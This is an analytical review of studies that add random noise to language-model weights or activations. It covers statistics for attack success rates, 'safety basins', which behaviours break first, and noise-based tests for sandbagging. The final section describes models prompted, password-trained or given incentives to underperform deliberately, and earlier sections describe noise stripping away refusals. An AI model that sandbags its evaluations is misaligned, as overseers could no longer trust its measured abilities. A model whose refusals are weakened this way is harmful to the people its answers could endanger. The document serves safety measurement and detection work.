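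An average score over noise draws doesn't show how much the draws differ. Chen and colleagues say a model has a σ-basin if its average score under noise is at most τ below its original score. With τ = 0.1, a model that starts at 1 could pass because every noised copy scores 0.9, or because nine in ten copies score 1 and the tenth refuses nothing and scores 0.

Their stricter definition is the share of random directions that leave the score exactly at its best value. This reveals the bad tenth, but the share depends on the number of requests in the test. If each request had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of changing its result, about 92 per cent of directions would pass a test of 80 requests, but only 59 per cent would pass a test of 520.

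### How many requests

If a model answers a share p of n independent requests, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an attack success rate of 5 per cent on 80 requests, that is 2.4 percentage points. The usual interval of two standard errors either side works badly for rates near zero, so Wan and colleagues use the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

At 95 per cent confidence (z = 1.96), 4 successes in 80 give a range of 2.0 to 12.2 per cent. Even with no successes in 80, the range extends to 4.6 per cent. For example, Peng and colleagues found a rate for Vicuna-7B-v1.5 of 5.0 per cent on the first 80 AdvBench requests but 2.5 per cent on all 520.

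The true uncertainty is larger if requests resemble each other. AdvBench contains near-duplicate requests, and Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 chosen to exclude them.

When a tester compares a noised model with the original on the same requests, only the requests whose results changed provide information about the difference. Suppose nine requests went from refused to answered and one went the other way. An exact McNemar test gives the probability that ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly, which is about 2 per cent. This is evidence about only one noised model, and other draws of the noise may behave differently.

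### How many draws

Sending more requests to each noised model can't make up for having few draws of noise, because all the requests to one model share the same draw. Suppose a tester sends 80 requests to each of ten noised models, and five models refuse everything while five answer everything. The attack success rate is 50 per cent. Treating the 800 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 points, but calculating it from the spread of the ten models' rates gives about 17 points.

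Results can differ sharply between noise draws near the edge of a basin, where refusal fails at different noise levels in different directions. The simplest way to account for this is to calculate one rate per draw, then divide the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of draws to get the standard error of their mean.

Three directions were enough for Peng and colleagues to get a stable average VISAGE, but showing that most directions leave a behaviour intact takes many more. If a share q of directions leave it intact, the chance that n random draws all do so is qⁿ. A tester who sees no failure in 44 draws can say with 99 per cent confidence that over 90 per cent of directions are harmless at that noise level, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. With three draws and no failure, the tester can say only that more than 21 per cent are harmless, at the same confidence.

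| Failures seen | Draws needed to show that over 90% of directions are harmless, with 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 81 |

The tester has to set the number of noise draws and define a failure before starting. If the tester keeps drawing until the model passes, the result supports less confidence than the table lists.

Chen and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B with AdvBench, using the Clopper-Pearson interval. If x of n draws succeed, its lower limit is the share p for which:

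P(X ≥ x | p) = γ/2

X is the number of successes expected by chance, and γ is the allowed error, here 0.01. They report that, with 100,000 samples, over 90 per cent of directions leave the safety score exactly at its best value at σ = 0.01, and over 65 per cent do at σ = 0.02. Their interval divides the allowed error between an upper and a lower limit, so showing that the share is above 90 per cent would take 51 draws with no failures, instead of the 44 needed if all the error were assigned to the lower limit.

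The noise scales in this result look ten times too large. The appendix that reports it also misquotes the σ used in the paper's theory section as 0.03 instead of 0.003. In the tabulated direction, the safety score stays at exactly 1 only up to 0.001, and coding ability falls to zero by 0.006. The result is more plausible for σ = 0.001 and 0.002.

Testers also need to separate the average draw from the worst. If each draw has a chance p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in K draws is:

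1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each draw of noise has a 1 per cent chance of success (p = 0.01), the chance of at least one success rises from 1 per cent for one draw to 60 per cent for 90 draws. The same happens with repeated answers from an unchanged model. Nguyen and colleagues had no successes with Llama 2 on 50 plain harmful requests. When they sampled 100 answers to each request and counted the request as a success if any answer succeeded, the rate was 100 per cent by keywords and 50 per cent by the rubric. A worst-case figure therefore cannot be interpreted without the number of attempts. The same is true of the improvement ratio (φ), which is the best score of any noised model divided by the score without noise.

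### A specimen results table

The figures below are made up and only show the layout. They are for 20 draws per noise level and 520 requests per draw. Noise levels are percentages of the RMS of each layer's weights.

| Noise | Perplexity | General ability | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither | Harmful answers, lowest to highest draw | Draws with under 5% harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
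| 0 | 8.0 | 66% | 98% | 1% | 1% | – | – |
| 5% | 8.4 | 66% | 97% | 2% | 1% | 1–3% | 20 of 20 |
| 10% | 9.8 | 63% | 90% | 7% | 3% | 2–19% | 13 of 20 |
| 15% | 12.5 | 58% | 61% | 28% | 11% | 3–64% | 4 of 20 |
| 20% | 17.8 | 49% | 22% | 31% | 47% | 11–58% | 0 of 20 |

When noise rises from 15 to 20 per cent, the model refuses far less often but gives harmful answers at almost the same rate, because most of the lost refusals turn into nonsense. Scoring by keywords would count that nonsense as successful attacks, so the measured attack success rate would double from 39 to 78 per cent.

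A reader should also expect the report of a test to give:

- The scorer's version, its instructions and its cutoff. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, one set of ratings from 1 to 5 gave an attack success rate of 4.6 per cent when ratings of 3 or more counted, and 1.3 per cent when only a 5 did.
- A hand-labelled sample from several noise levels, including the highest, with the scorer's errors in each direction.
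- The temperature, the number of answers per request, and how much of each answer the scorer read. The HarmBench classifier read only the first 1,500 characters in Wan and colleagues' tests, so it would miss harmful content that came later.
- The seeds and the saved answers, so that someone else can score the same text with a different classifier.

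## Which behaviours break first

The order in which weight noise breaks behaviours varies between models. Coding fails before refusal in some models and after it in others, and changing the scoring method can reverse the order within one model. General knowledge usually lasts longer than coding.

Studies also disagree about how refusal fails. Peng and colleagues found that it holds steady and then collapses, while knowledge declines gradually. Chen and colleagues found that every ability they tested holds steady and then collapses. In *Aligned but Fragile*, refusal weakens a little with each increase in noise. The studies used different harmful requests, noise ranges and scoring methods, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

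### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues found a safety basin, a range of weight changes within which refusal stays almost constant, in four chat models: Vicuna-7B-v1.5, LLaMA2-7B-chat, LLaMA3-8B-instruct and Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2. At the basin's edge, the attack success rate rose almost vertically. The basin's depth and width varied between models, but its shape was the same when the researchers moved the weights along two random directions at once. The basin also appeared when they replaced the AdvBench prompts with requests covering 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

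Peng and colleagues were surprised that LLaMA2-7B-chat still refused harmful requests after small changes to its weights. Other researchers had removed refusal by fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples, which suggested that small changes would be enough to break it. Peng and colleagues first saw otherwise when they moved the model's weights in a straight line towards those of its base model, which has had no safety training. Even in that direction, the nearest models refused as reliably as the original.

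There is much less evidence for the contrast with knowledge. Peng and colleagues moved the weights of one model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, along one random direction and scored it on three MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy. They say in their abstract that ability peaks at the trained weights and declines gradually on either side. In their appendix, however, the abstract algebra score peaks again at α = 0.2, where the noise is a fifth as long as each layer's weights, and the foreign policy score is slightly higher at 0.15 than at zero.

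MMLU has only 100 abstract algebra questions, so a score of 30 per cent would have a standard error of 4.6 points, and the extra peak may be due to chance. The three curves are reasonable evidence that some knowledge scores lack a sharp edge, but weak evidence for Peng and colleagues' further conclusion that the basin shape is unique to safety.

### Basins for knowledge, mathematics and coding

Chen and colleagues made the same comparison on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8B Mistral model. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, school mathematics with GSM8K, coding with HumanEval and refusal with AdvBench, and found a basin for every score in every model.

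The order of failure differed between models. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the refusal basin was markedly narrower than the general-knowledge basin. Chen and colleagues plotted only one random direction per model, though they say other directions gave nearly identical results.

Their coding scores for Qwen2.5-7B show what the edge of a basin looks like:

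| Noise scale (σ) | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

The coding score declines gradually by 0.14 before it collapses. Chen and colleagues rescale every curve to run from 0 at its best score to 1 at its worst, which makes widths easy to compare but hides how far each score falls. Coding falls to zero, for example, whereas guessing on MMLU still scores about 25 per cent.

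The order in Qwen2.5-7B also depends on what counts as breaking. Refusal stays at exactly 1 up to σ = 0.001, while mathematics (0.84) and general knowledge (0.76) keep their scores up to σ = 0.0015. A tester looking for the first change would conclude that refusal breaks before either of them, although the refusal basin is about as wide as the knowledge one. But noise can only lower a perfect score, whereas a score of 0.76 can stay level if as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong.

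Coding may fail early because a program needs many correct tokens in a row. If noise ruins each token independently with a probability of 0.5 per cent, a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question survives 99.5 per cent of the time, a refusal that depends on its first five tokens survives 97.5 per cent of the time, and a 150-token program survives only 47 per cent of the time. Length can't be the whole reason, since mathematics also needs long answers and held up better than coding in Llama and Qwen. Mathematics may tolerate more errors because many wordings lead to the same number, while one misplaced bracket can stop a program from running.

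Chen and colleagues argue instead that pre-training creates a wide basin for basic ability, and that later training carves narrower basins near it for safety, mathematics and coding. Their results fit this only in part, because refusal also comes from later training, but its basin in Llama and Qwen is as wide as the one for general knowledge. They tested only chat versions, reasoning that base models can't hold a conversation, so the comparison couldn't show which stage of training produced which basin.

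Difficulty seems to matter too. Chen and colleagues report that easier tests such as MMLU tend to have wider basins than harder ones such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They found a similar pattern in three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters that read images and text. In all three, recognising text in an image had the widest basin, while reasoning about charts, answering specialist questions and responding safely to hateful requests had narrower ones.

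### How a gradual change causes a sudden failure

Chen and colleagues no longer find basins when they score Qwen2.5-7B on probabilities instead of written answers. The same noise can produce a basin in the written answers and a smooth curve in the probabilities, because a model's probabilities can change a lot before its choice does.

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a numerical score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Suppose only two openings are likely, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. If the refusal leads by a gap m, its probability is:

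P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A model that always picks the most probable token will refuse as long as m is above zero. For small changes along one direction in weight space, the gap closes roughly in proportion to the noise. If it starts at 4 and shrinks by 1 for every 0.001 of noise, the results are:

| Noise scale | Gap | Probability of refusal | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% | Refuse |
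| 0.001 | 3 | 95% | Refuse |
| 0.002 | 2 | 88% | Refuse |
| 0.003 | 1 | 73% | Refuse |
| 0.0039 | 0.1 | 52% | Refuse |
| 0.0041 | −0.1 | 48% | Answer |
| 0.005 | −1 | 27% | Answer |

A score based on probability starts to fall at once, while a score based on which token the model picks stays perfect until the gap closes, then drops to zero. If the model instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, its refusal rate would decline smoothly, following the third column. A tester who raises the temperature can therefore make the edge of a basin look less sharp.

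This explains why a single request fails suddenly, but a benchmark averages over many requests, so how steeply its score falls depends on how much their gaps differ. Suppose 80 requests have gaps spread evenly between 3.5 and 4.5, and noise closes every gap at the same rate. The model refuses all 80 until the noise is strong enough to close a gap of 3.5, and refuses none once it can close a gap of 4.5. If the gaps are instead spread evenly from 0 to 8, refusals start to fail as soon as noise is added, half have failed by 4, and the last fails at 8. The average gap is 4 in both cases, but only the first produces a steep-sided basin.

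The step that Peng and colleagues saw therefore suggests that their models refused most AdvBench requests by similar margins. Safety training could explain this if it teaches a model to begin nearly every refusal in the same few ways. Margins on knowledge questions probably vary more, because a model gives some correct answers a high probability and others barely more than the alternatives.

Differences in margin may also help explain why the two studies disagree about knowledge. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the earlier study's use of likelihoods. But MMLU is usually scored by checking whether the most probable of the four answer letters is correct, which is also a right-or-wrong score. If Peng and colleagues scored it this way, something else must explain their gradual curves, such as a wide spread of margins or the small number of questions.

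Unchanged token choices don't fully explain the basins either. Chen and colleagues asked nine noised copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a strategy to hack a government database, with each copy always choosing the most probable token. If the noise had been too weak to change any choice, all nine would have repeated the original refusal word for word. Several reworded it, and one offered advice on cybersecurity instead, but none complied. The noise changed which refusal the model wrote without making a harmful answer more likely than a refusal.

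This result comes from a single request, and the reported noise scale of 0.01 is probably ten times too large, as in the larger AdvBench test. The result still suggests that a behaviour with many acceptable wordings can survive changes that would ruin a behaviour with only one correct form.

### Refusal that weakens gradually

*Aligned but Fragile* found no flat region in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Attack success rose and ability fell at each of three levels of weight noise:

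| Weight noise (unit not stated) | Harmful answers, by HarmBench classifier | Answers without a refusal phrase | Average task accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 67.8% | 8.3 |
| 1 | 14.7% | 16.3% | 64.9% | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 15.7% | 21.7% | 62.3% | 13.9 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 28.3% | 59.9% | 20.8 |

The choice of requests may account for much of the difference from the safety basin. *Aligned but Fragile* uses HarmBench requests, and a keyword check counted 13.3 per cent of the unmodified model's answers as compliant. Peng and colleagues found that the same model answered only 0.38 per cent of AdvBench requests, though they gave it LLaMA2's cautious system prompt. A model that answers one HarmBench request in eight probably refuses many others by narrow margins, so even weak noise will make it answer some of them.

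Another difference is that Peng and colleagues increased the noise until their models produced only fragments, whereas the strongest noise in this table still left a working model. *Aligned but Fragile* goes one level further, to σ = 3, on a version of the model with 100 extra steps of safety training. Perplexity reached 63.6, and the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 14.7 per cent at σ = 2 to 32.3 per cent, though the model still refused about two thirds of the requests. The HarmBench rate fell from 12.0 to 11.3 per cent, so the drop in refusals didn't produce more harmful answers.

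The rise in harmful answers is also less certain than it appears in the table. Every weight-noise rate reported for the original model is a whole number of requests out of 300, which is what a single draw of noise at each level would give. If so, harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 32 to 50. The 6-percentage-point rise would have a standard error of 2.8 points if the two sets of answers were independent. The fall in answers containing refusal phrases, from 260 to 215, is much clearer. Neither comparison shows how much the results would change with another draw of noise.

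To ask whether refusal or ability breaks first, a tester has to put them on a common scale. One way is to calculate the share of each that survives:

R(σ) = (s(σ) − g) / (s(0) − g)

Here s(σ) is the score at noise scale σ, and g is the score of a model that has lost the ability altogether. For refusal, counted by refusal phrases, g is zero. For the 11 tasks in *Aligned but Fragile*, a reasonable estimate of g is the 31.3 per cent that Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored after harsh quantisation had wrecked it. At σ = 2, this gives:

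| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 67.8% → 59.9% | 68.4% → 59.6% |
| Share of accuracy above guessing lost | 22% | 24% |
| Answers with a refusal phrase | 86.7% → 71.7% | 66.7% → 60.1% |
| Share of refusals lost | 17% | 10% |

By this measure, neither model lost a larger share of its refusals than of its accuracy. In Qwen2, the percentage loss in accuracy was more than twice the percentage loss in refusals. The two losses were closer in Llama-3. Without the adjustment for guessing, Llama-3 lost only 12 per cent of its accuracy, which would make refusal look more fragile.

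Refusal looks far worse when the same figures are reported as a rise in failures. Llama-3 lost 17 per cent of its refusals, and its answers without a refusal phrase more than doubled. A developer worried about harm has good reason to quote the doubling, because each additional answer may do damage. But a comparison of which behaviour breaks first has to use the same kind of ratio for both. Comparing the growth of a small failure rate with the decline of a large success rate will nearly always make refusal appear to break first.

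The HarmBench rate can't replace refusal phrases in this formula, because a model that writes only nonsense would count as perfectly safe.

### Noise in the activations

Refusal seems to break before reasoning when noise is added to a model's activations. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to models' activations. Harmful output rose by up to 27 per cent, while chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, stayed largely intact. The same may not be true of noise added to weights.

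*Aligned but Fragile* allows a direct comparison, because it applies both kinds of noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are the strongest settings of each, which damage perplexity about equally:

| | Weight noise | Activation noise |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 20.8 | 22.3 |
| Task accuracy | 59.9% | 51.8% |
| Harmful answers, by HarmBench classifier | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Answers without a refusal phrase | 28.3% | 56.0% |

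Activation noise removed far more refusals than weight noise, and it also reduced accuracy more. The difference in harmful answers also appeared at weaker settings, where the model gave harmful answers to 20.3 per cent of requests under activation noise that raised perplexity to 12.3, compared with 15.7 per cent under weight noise that raised it to 13.9. Because the two kinds of noise can affect refusal differently even when matched by perplexity, a tester can't use the effect of one to estimate the effect of the other.

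At the strongest activation noise, the model had lost 44 per cent of its accuracy above guessing and 49 per cent of its refusals. Those shares are close, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that activation noise damages refusal in particular. Most of the tasks don't require written reasoning, so they don't test Shahani and colleagues' finding about reasoning.

Reasoning can also break first. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) adds noise inside Ouro models, which pass their intermediate results through the same layers several times before producing each token. Weak noise had no noticeable effect. At a noise amplitude of 2, the versions trained to reason before answering stopped doing so and opened with a one-line refusal instead, which raised their refusal rate. At that amplitude, the 1.4-billion-parameter version followed a harmful request in six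 of 200 answers to safety prompts (3 per cent). At an amplitude of 8, some of the models stopped refusing, but they wrote broken or off-topic text rather than harmful answers.

These models have an unusual design, and noise inside a loop can build up with each repetition. The result still matters for anyone testing a reasoning model, because a rising refusal rate under noise may mean that the model has stopped reasoning about the request. A tester who also asks harmless questions can see whether the model has begun to refuse those too.

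### System prompts, and noise that increases refusal

The system prompt can change how a model's refusals respond to noise more than the choice of model does. Peng and colleagues measured this with VISAGE, their summary score for the whole noise range, on which higher means safer:

| Model | Default prompt | No system prompt | Role-play prompt | LLaMA2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 80.7 | 86.6 | 85.3 |
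| LLaMA3-8B-instruct | None | 81.1 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 52.7 | 85.7 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Every model except LLaMA3 scored higher with the role-play prompt, which describes the model as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", than with no system prompt. Two models scored slightly higher with it than with their default prompts. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 depends most on its system prompt, losing 53 points without one.

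That fall doesn't necessarily mean that Mistral's refusals became more sensitive to noise, because VISAGE depends on both the depth and the width of a basin. A model that already answers most harmful requests without a system prompt would score about 20 even if noise changed nothing. Distinguishing these cases requires the attack success rate without noise, measured under each prompt.

In Peng and colleagues' table, LLaMA2's prompt lowered the safety score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 by 8 points compared with that model's own default prompt, and that of Vicuna-7B-v1.3 by 2. These results contradict their claim that the prompt "universally enhances safety across models". Some of its apparent benefit elsewhere may come from keyword scoring, if noised models repeated refusal words from the prompt.

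Oddly, with no system prompt, Vicuna's attack success rate was higher at the trained weights than at slightly shifted weights on either side, so a little noise made it refuse more often. Peng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning rarely included an empty system prompt and so didn't reach the safest nearby weights for that case. They attribute the result to version 1.3 in the text but to version 1.5 in the plot's caption. The version matters because removing the prompt raises the attack success rate by about 26 points in version 1.3 but only about 4 in version 1.5.

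A simpler explanation is that, without a system prompt, Vicuna may be close to refusing many of the requests it complies with. Noise can turn those responses into refusals, just as it can turn narrow refusals into compliance. Whether refusal rises or falls then depends on how many requests lie close to each side of the boundary between complying and refusing. Noise will therefore probably increase refusal in some poorly aligned models, and the increase isn't a sign that they are safe.

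### Larger models and longer training

Larger models tolerate more noise. Chen and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The smallest had no clear basin, and its scores changed smoothly, as they do in small networks. The 32-billion model's basins for knowledge, mathematics, safety and coding were nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's, measured by the noise on each weight. The larger model also has more than four times as many weights, so the total length of the noise it tolerated was about four times as great.

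Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in LLaMA2-13B-chat than in the 7B version. They scaled noise to the size of each layer's weights, while Chen and colleagues used the same noise scale throughout, so the tendency of larger models to have wider basins doesn't seem to depend on how the noise is scaled. However, the evidence covers only two model families, and Peng and colleagues compared only two sizes. Neither result shows whether the order of failure changes with size. If all four basins grow at the same rate, a larger model would withstand more noise but lose its behaviours in the same order.

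Longer pre-training may make models more sensitive to weight noise, the opposite of the effect of greater size. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added Gaussian noise in proportion to the spread of each weight's random starting values. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise raised its perplexity.

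Measuring the change in perplexity instead of loss could in principle have distorted this trend, but it can't have created it. If noise raises the loss by Δ, the change in perplexity is:

noised perplexity − original perplexity = original perplexity × (e^Δ − 1)

Longer training lowers the original perplexity, which on its own would make the change smaller. Springer and colleagues found that the change grew, so Δ must have grown too.

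The models that trained longer also performed better before noise was added, so they weren't always worse after it. As training continued, the perplexity of the noised models first fell because the underlying model was improving, then rose because its growing sensitivity to noise outweighed the improvement. The rise began earlier when the noise was stronger. A tester who used only one noise scale could therefore conclude that extra training helped or that it hurt, depending on the scale.

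Chen and colleagues report that basins widen during pre-training and suggest that extra training might make a model more robust. They describe their study and that of Springer and colleagues as complementary but don't reconcile the findings. The difference may come from how long the models trained. Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times a common guideline of 20. In their main experiment, Springer and colleagues trained a 30-million-parameter model in runs ranging from 133 to about 4,300 tokens per parameter. The basin may widen early in training, and the weights may become more sensitive much later.

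The training schedule could also contribute. Springer and colleagues trained each model in its own complete run, with the size of the training steps falling to zero by the end. Chen and colleagues appear to have used snapshots from partway through a single run, before the step size had fallen to zero, and this can affect how the models respond to noise.

Neither study measured refusal at different lengths of pre-training, and the available comparison between chat models doesn't follow the trend in perplexity. Springer and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B was pre-trained on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, yet LLaMA3 scored higher than LLaMA2 on VISAGE when both used LLaMA2's system prompt. The two models also had different safety training, which could easily outweigh any effect of longer pre-training. Heavily pre-trained models may well lose fluency sooner under noise,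 but this doesn't show that they lose refusal sooner.

### Finding the order for a particular model

Chen and colleagues and *Aligned but Fragile* together compare refusal with ability under weight noise in five chat models. Only Mistral clearly lost refusal before general knowledge, so the evidence doesn't support the common assumption that random noise removes safety training first. All five models have seven or eight billion parameters, and these results don't show whether the largest current models behave the same way. The pattern for coding is suggestive but is based on two models.

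A tester who needs to know the order in which a model's behaviours break has to measure it on that model, testing every behaviour on the same noised copies. Scores from different noise draws or different papers can differ because of the noise rather than the behaviours.

For each draw, the tester can then find the noise scale at which the surviving share R falls to one half. In the coding results for Qwen2.5-7B, this happens just above σ = 0.005. Half is an arbitrary threshold, and a developer might care more about losing the first 5 per cent of refusals, so the comparison is worth repeating at a stricter level such as R = 0.95. If the behaviours break in a different order at that level, as they do for Qwen2.5-7B between first change and collapse, the report should give both orders.

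Counting how often each behaviour fails first across noise draws shows whether the order is reliable. Suppose a tester uses 20 draws, and refusal reaches its halfway point before coding in 16 of them. If neither behaviour tended to fail first, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. A split of 12 to 8 could easily occur by chance, and the tester would report that the two fail at about the same noise level. The order may also change with a different system prompt or set of requests.

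## Using noise to find ability that a model withholds

If noise disrupts some behaviours before others, it may disrupt a model's tendency to underperform deliberately before it damages the ability the model is withholding. Tice and colleagues based a test for this deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, on that idea.

If a model isn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), its weights already give close to its best score, so random changes should mostly lower it. In a sandbagging model, noise will raise the score if it disables whatever is suppressing performance but leaves most of the model's ability intact. On this reasoning, a score that rises under noise is evidence of sandbagging.

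Later work found that some honest models improve a good deal under noise and some models trained to underperform barely improve, which weakens both parts of the argument. Noise does recover ability in some models prompted to do badly, but the measure Tice and colleagues use can exaggerate the recovery.

### The improvement ratio

Tice and colleagues took five draws at each of 100 evenly spaced noise levels up to σ = 0.01, which makes 500 noised models. They then calculated the improvement ratio:

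φ = m / b

Here φ is the model's best score under noise, m, divided by its score without noise, b. A model that scores 50 per cent without noise and at best 60 per cent with it has a φ of 1.2. The control is the same model when nothing is making it underperform. If φ is clearly higher for the suspect model than for the control, that counts as a sign of sandbagging. Tice and colleagues call this pattern a "reliable, model-agnostic signal".

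Researchers rarely have a model that they know to be sandbagging for its own reasons, so they have to make one. Tice and colleagues did so in three ways:

- **An instruction.** The prompt tells the model to get questions wrong.
- **A password.** Fine-tuning teaches the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password.
- **An incentive.** The prompt gives the model a reason to do badly but never tells it to.

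With an instruction, φ was higher than in the control for all 17 pairs of model and benchmark. (The number 17 comes from the text, but the results table has 18 pairs with p-values, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.) The smallest ratio was 1.178, for Llama-3-8B on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, compared with 1.074 for the control. The largest was 10.286, for Phi-3-medium on AI2, a set of science questions, compared with 1.028 for the control.

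The incentive setting used Mistral Large, a model of about 120 billion parameters, on 30 problems. The model scored 66.6 per cent without noise, and two copies with noise added to their weights scored 100 per cent.

The 17 comparisons share models and questions, so they aren't independent. If they were, and sandbagging had no effect on φ, all 17 would favour the sandbagging model only about once in 131,000 times. A bigger problem is that φ can favour the sandbagging model even when noise recovers no ability.

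### Low starting scores and high ones

No score can exceed 100 per cent, so a φ of 10.286 means that Phi-3-medium started below 9.8 per cent. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25 per cent. Noise that merely scrambled the model's answers would therefore raise its score to about that level and give a φ of more than 2.5, even though the noised model would be useless.

Tice and colleagues give no table of starting scores, which makes the ratios hard to interpret. Several very different results are compatible with the ratios they report:

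| Score without noise | Best score under noise | φ | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 25% | 10.3 | Noise turned deliberate errors into guesses |
| 7% | 72% | 10.3 | Noise recovered much of the ability |
| 25% | 29.5% | 1.18 | A small recovery, or a lucky copy |
| 93% | 100% | 1.075 | An honest model with no room to improve further |

If the scores were whole percentages, only 7 and 72 would give 10.286. That would be a real recovery, since 72 per cent is far above guessing. But it is only a guess that the scores were whole percentages, and φ alone can't confirm it.

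The starting score also depends on how many questions the prompt instructs the model to miss. The instruction for the Llama and Mistral models was to miss "about three quarters" of the questions, and for the Phi-3 models it was to miss "the vast majority". A model that obeys the milder instruction starts near 25 per cent and can't have a φ above 4, while one that obeys the harsher instruction can easily reach 10. Differences in φ between these models therefore reflect the prompts as much as how easily noise disrupts sandbagging.

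A score far below chance is suspicious even before a tester adds noise. A model guessing at random on 100 four-option questions would score below 10% less than once in a thousand tests. To do that badly, a model has to recognise many of the right answers and avoid them, or write its answers in a form the scorer can't read. Reading a few dozen answers will usually show which. The largest ratios therefore come from models that a tester could have caught with less work.

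High starting scores distort the comparison in the opposite way, because φ cannot exceed 1/b. For a model that starts at 90 per cent, that limit is 1.11. Mistral Large's control had a φ of 1.075, which is the limit for a model that starts at 93 per cent. If the control started there, it too reached a perfect score under noise, and the ratios of 1.50 and 1.075 would mainly reflect the difference in starting scores.

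### The best of 500

The score m is a maximum, and the maximum of many scores is partly luck. Suppose noise has no effect on a model's true accuracy p, and K noised copies each answer n questions with independent errors. The best score will be roughly:

p + z·√(p(1 − p)/n)

The value of z is about 2.5 for 100 copies and 3.0 for 500. For a model whose true accuracy is 50 per cent, luck alone would give these ratios:

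| Questions | φ with 100 copies | φ with 500 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| 350 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.10 |

At light noise, real copies vary less than this because they mostly get the same questions wrong, so these figures are closer to an upper limit. Averaging the five draws at each noise level before taking the maximum would remove more than half of the excess, but it would also hide a recovery that happens in only one draw in five.

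The control has the same problem to a lesser degree. More noise makes an honest model worse, so its more heavily noised copies have little chance of getting the best score. Noise doesn't lower the score of a model already at chance, so any of its 500 copies could get the best score. If Llama-3-8B followed its prompt, it started near 25 per cent on WMDP, and its φ of 1.178 was a rise to about 29.5 per cent. On a test of 1,000 questions, the best of 500 guessing copies would score about 29.2 per cent. Tice and colleagues report p-values for the ratios, but a low p-value can show only that two ratios differ, not that recovered ability caused the difference.

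The Mistral Large result is stronger than a test of only 30 problems would suggest. If the model's true accuracy were two thirds, a given copy would solve all 30 by luck about once in 190,000 attempts, so luck would not be a credible explanation for two perfect scores. But 20 right out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 49 to 81 per cent. At 80 per cent, about one copy in 800 would get a perfect score by luck, so one such score among several hundred copies would be unremarkable, and two would be hard to explain by luck but not impossible.

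That result also has no error bars, and it disappeared when Tice and colleagues cut a single phrase from the prompt. It shows only that, in one wording of one scenario, noise can restore the score of a large model that underperforms without being told to. The claim is important enough to easily justify the effort of repeating the test on several hundred problems.

### Scoring the test more fairly

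A tester can remove most of the luck by splitting the questions in two, using one half to choose the best noised copy and the other to measure the score to report. Most of the copy's gain will carry over to the second half if it has recovered real ability, but not if it was chosen by luck.

When the tester knows the model's honest score h, because they wrote the sandbagging prompt or hold the password, a better measure than φ is the share of the missing ability that noise recovers:

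recovered share = (m₂ − b) / (h − b)

Here m₂ is the chosen copy's score on the second half. For example, a hypothetical model might score 45 per cent when told to do badly and 62 per cent without that instruction. The noised copy that does best on the first half of the questions scores 58 per cent there and 54 per cent on the second half. The recovered share is (54 − 45)/(62 − 45) = 9/17, or 53 per cent. Using the first half both to choose the copy and to score it would have given 13/17, or 76 per cent.

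In a real investigation, the tester is trying to find h. The most informative control is then an honest but weaker model with the same starting score as the suspect, because both have the same room to improve and the same amount to gain from guessing. If the tester instead compares the suspect with a strong honest model, or with itself under a normal prompt, the different starting scores could explain any difference in how noise affects the results.

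Tice and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell sandbagging models from honest ones, and its accuracy averaged 96.2 per cent. This is a good result for models that researchers have made to sandbag in known ways, but in practice the proportion of flagged models that are false alarms would depend on how common sandbagging is. If one model in 100 sandbagged and the classifier were right 96.2 per cent of the time for both kinds, only about a fifth of the models it flagged would be sandbagging. The classifier might also do worse on a model that underperforms in a way its training data didn't include.

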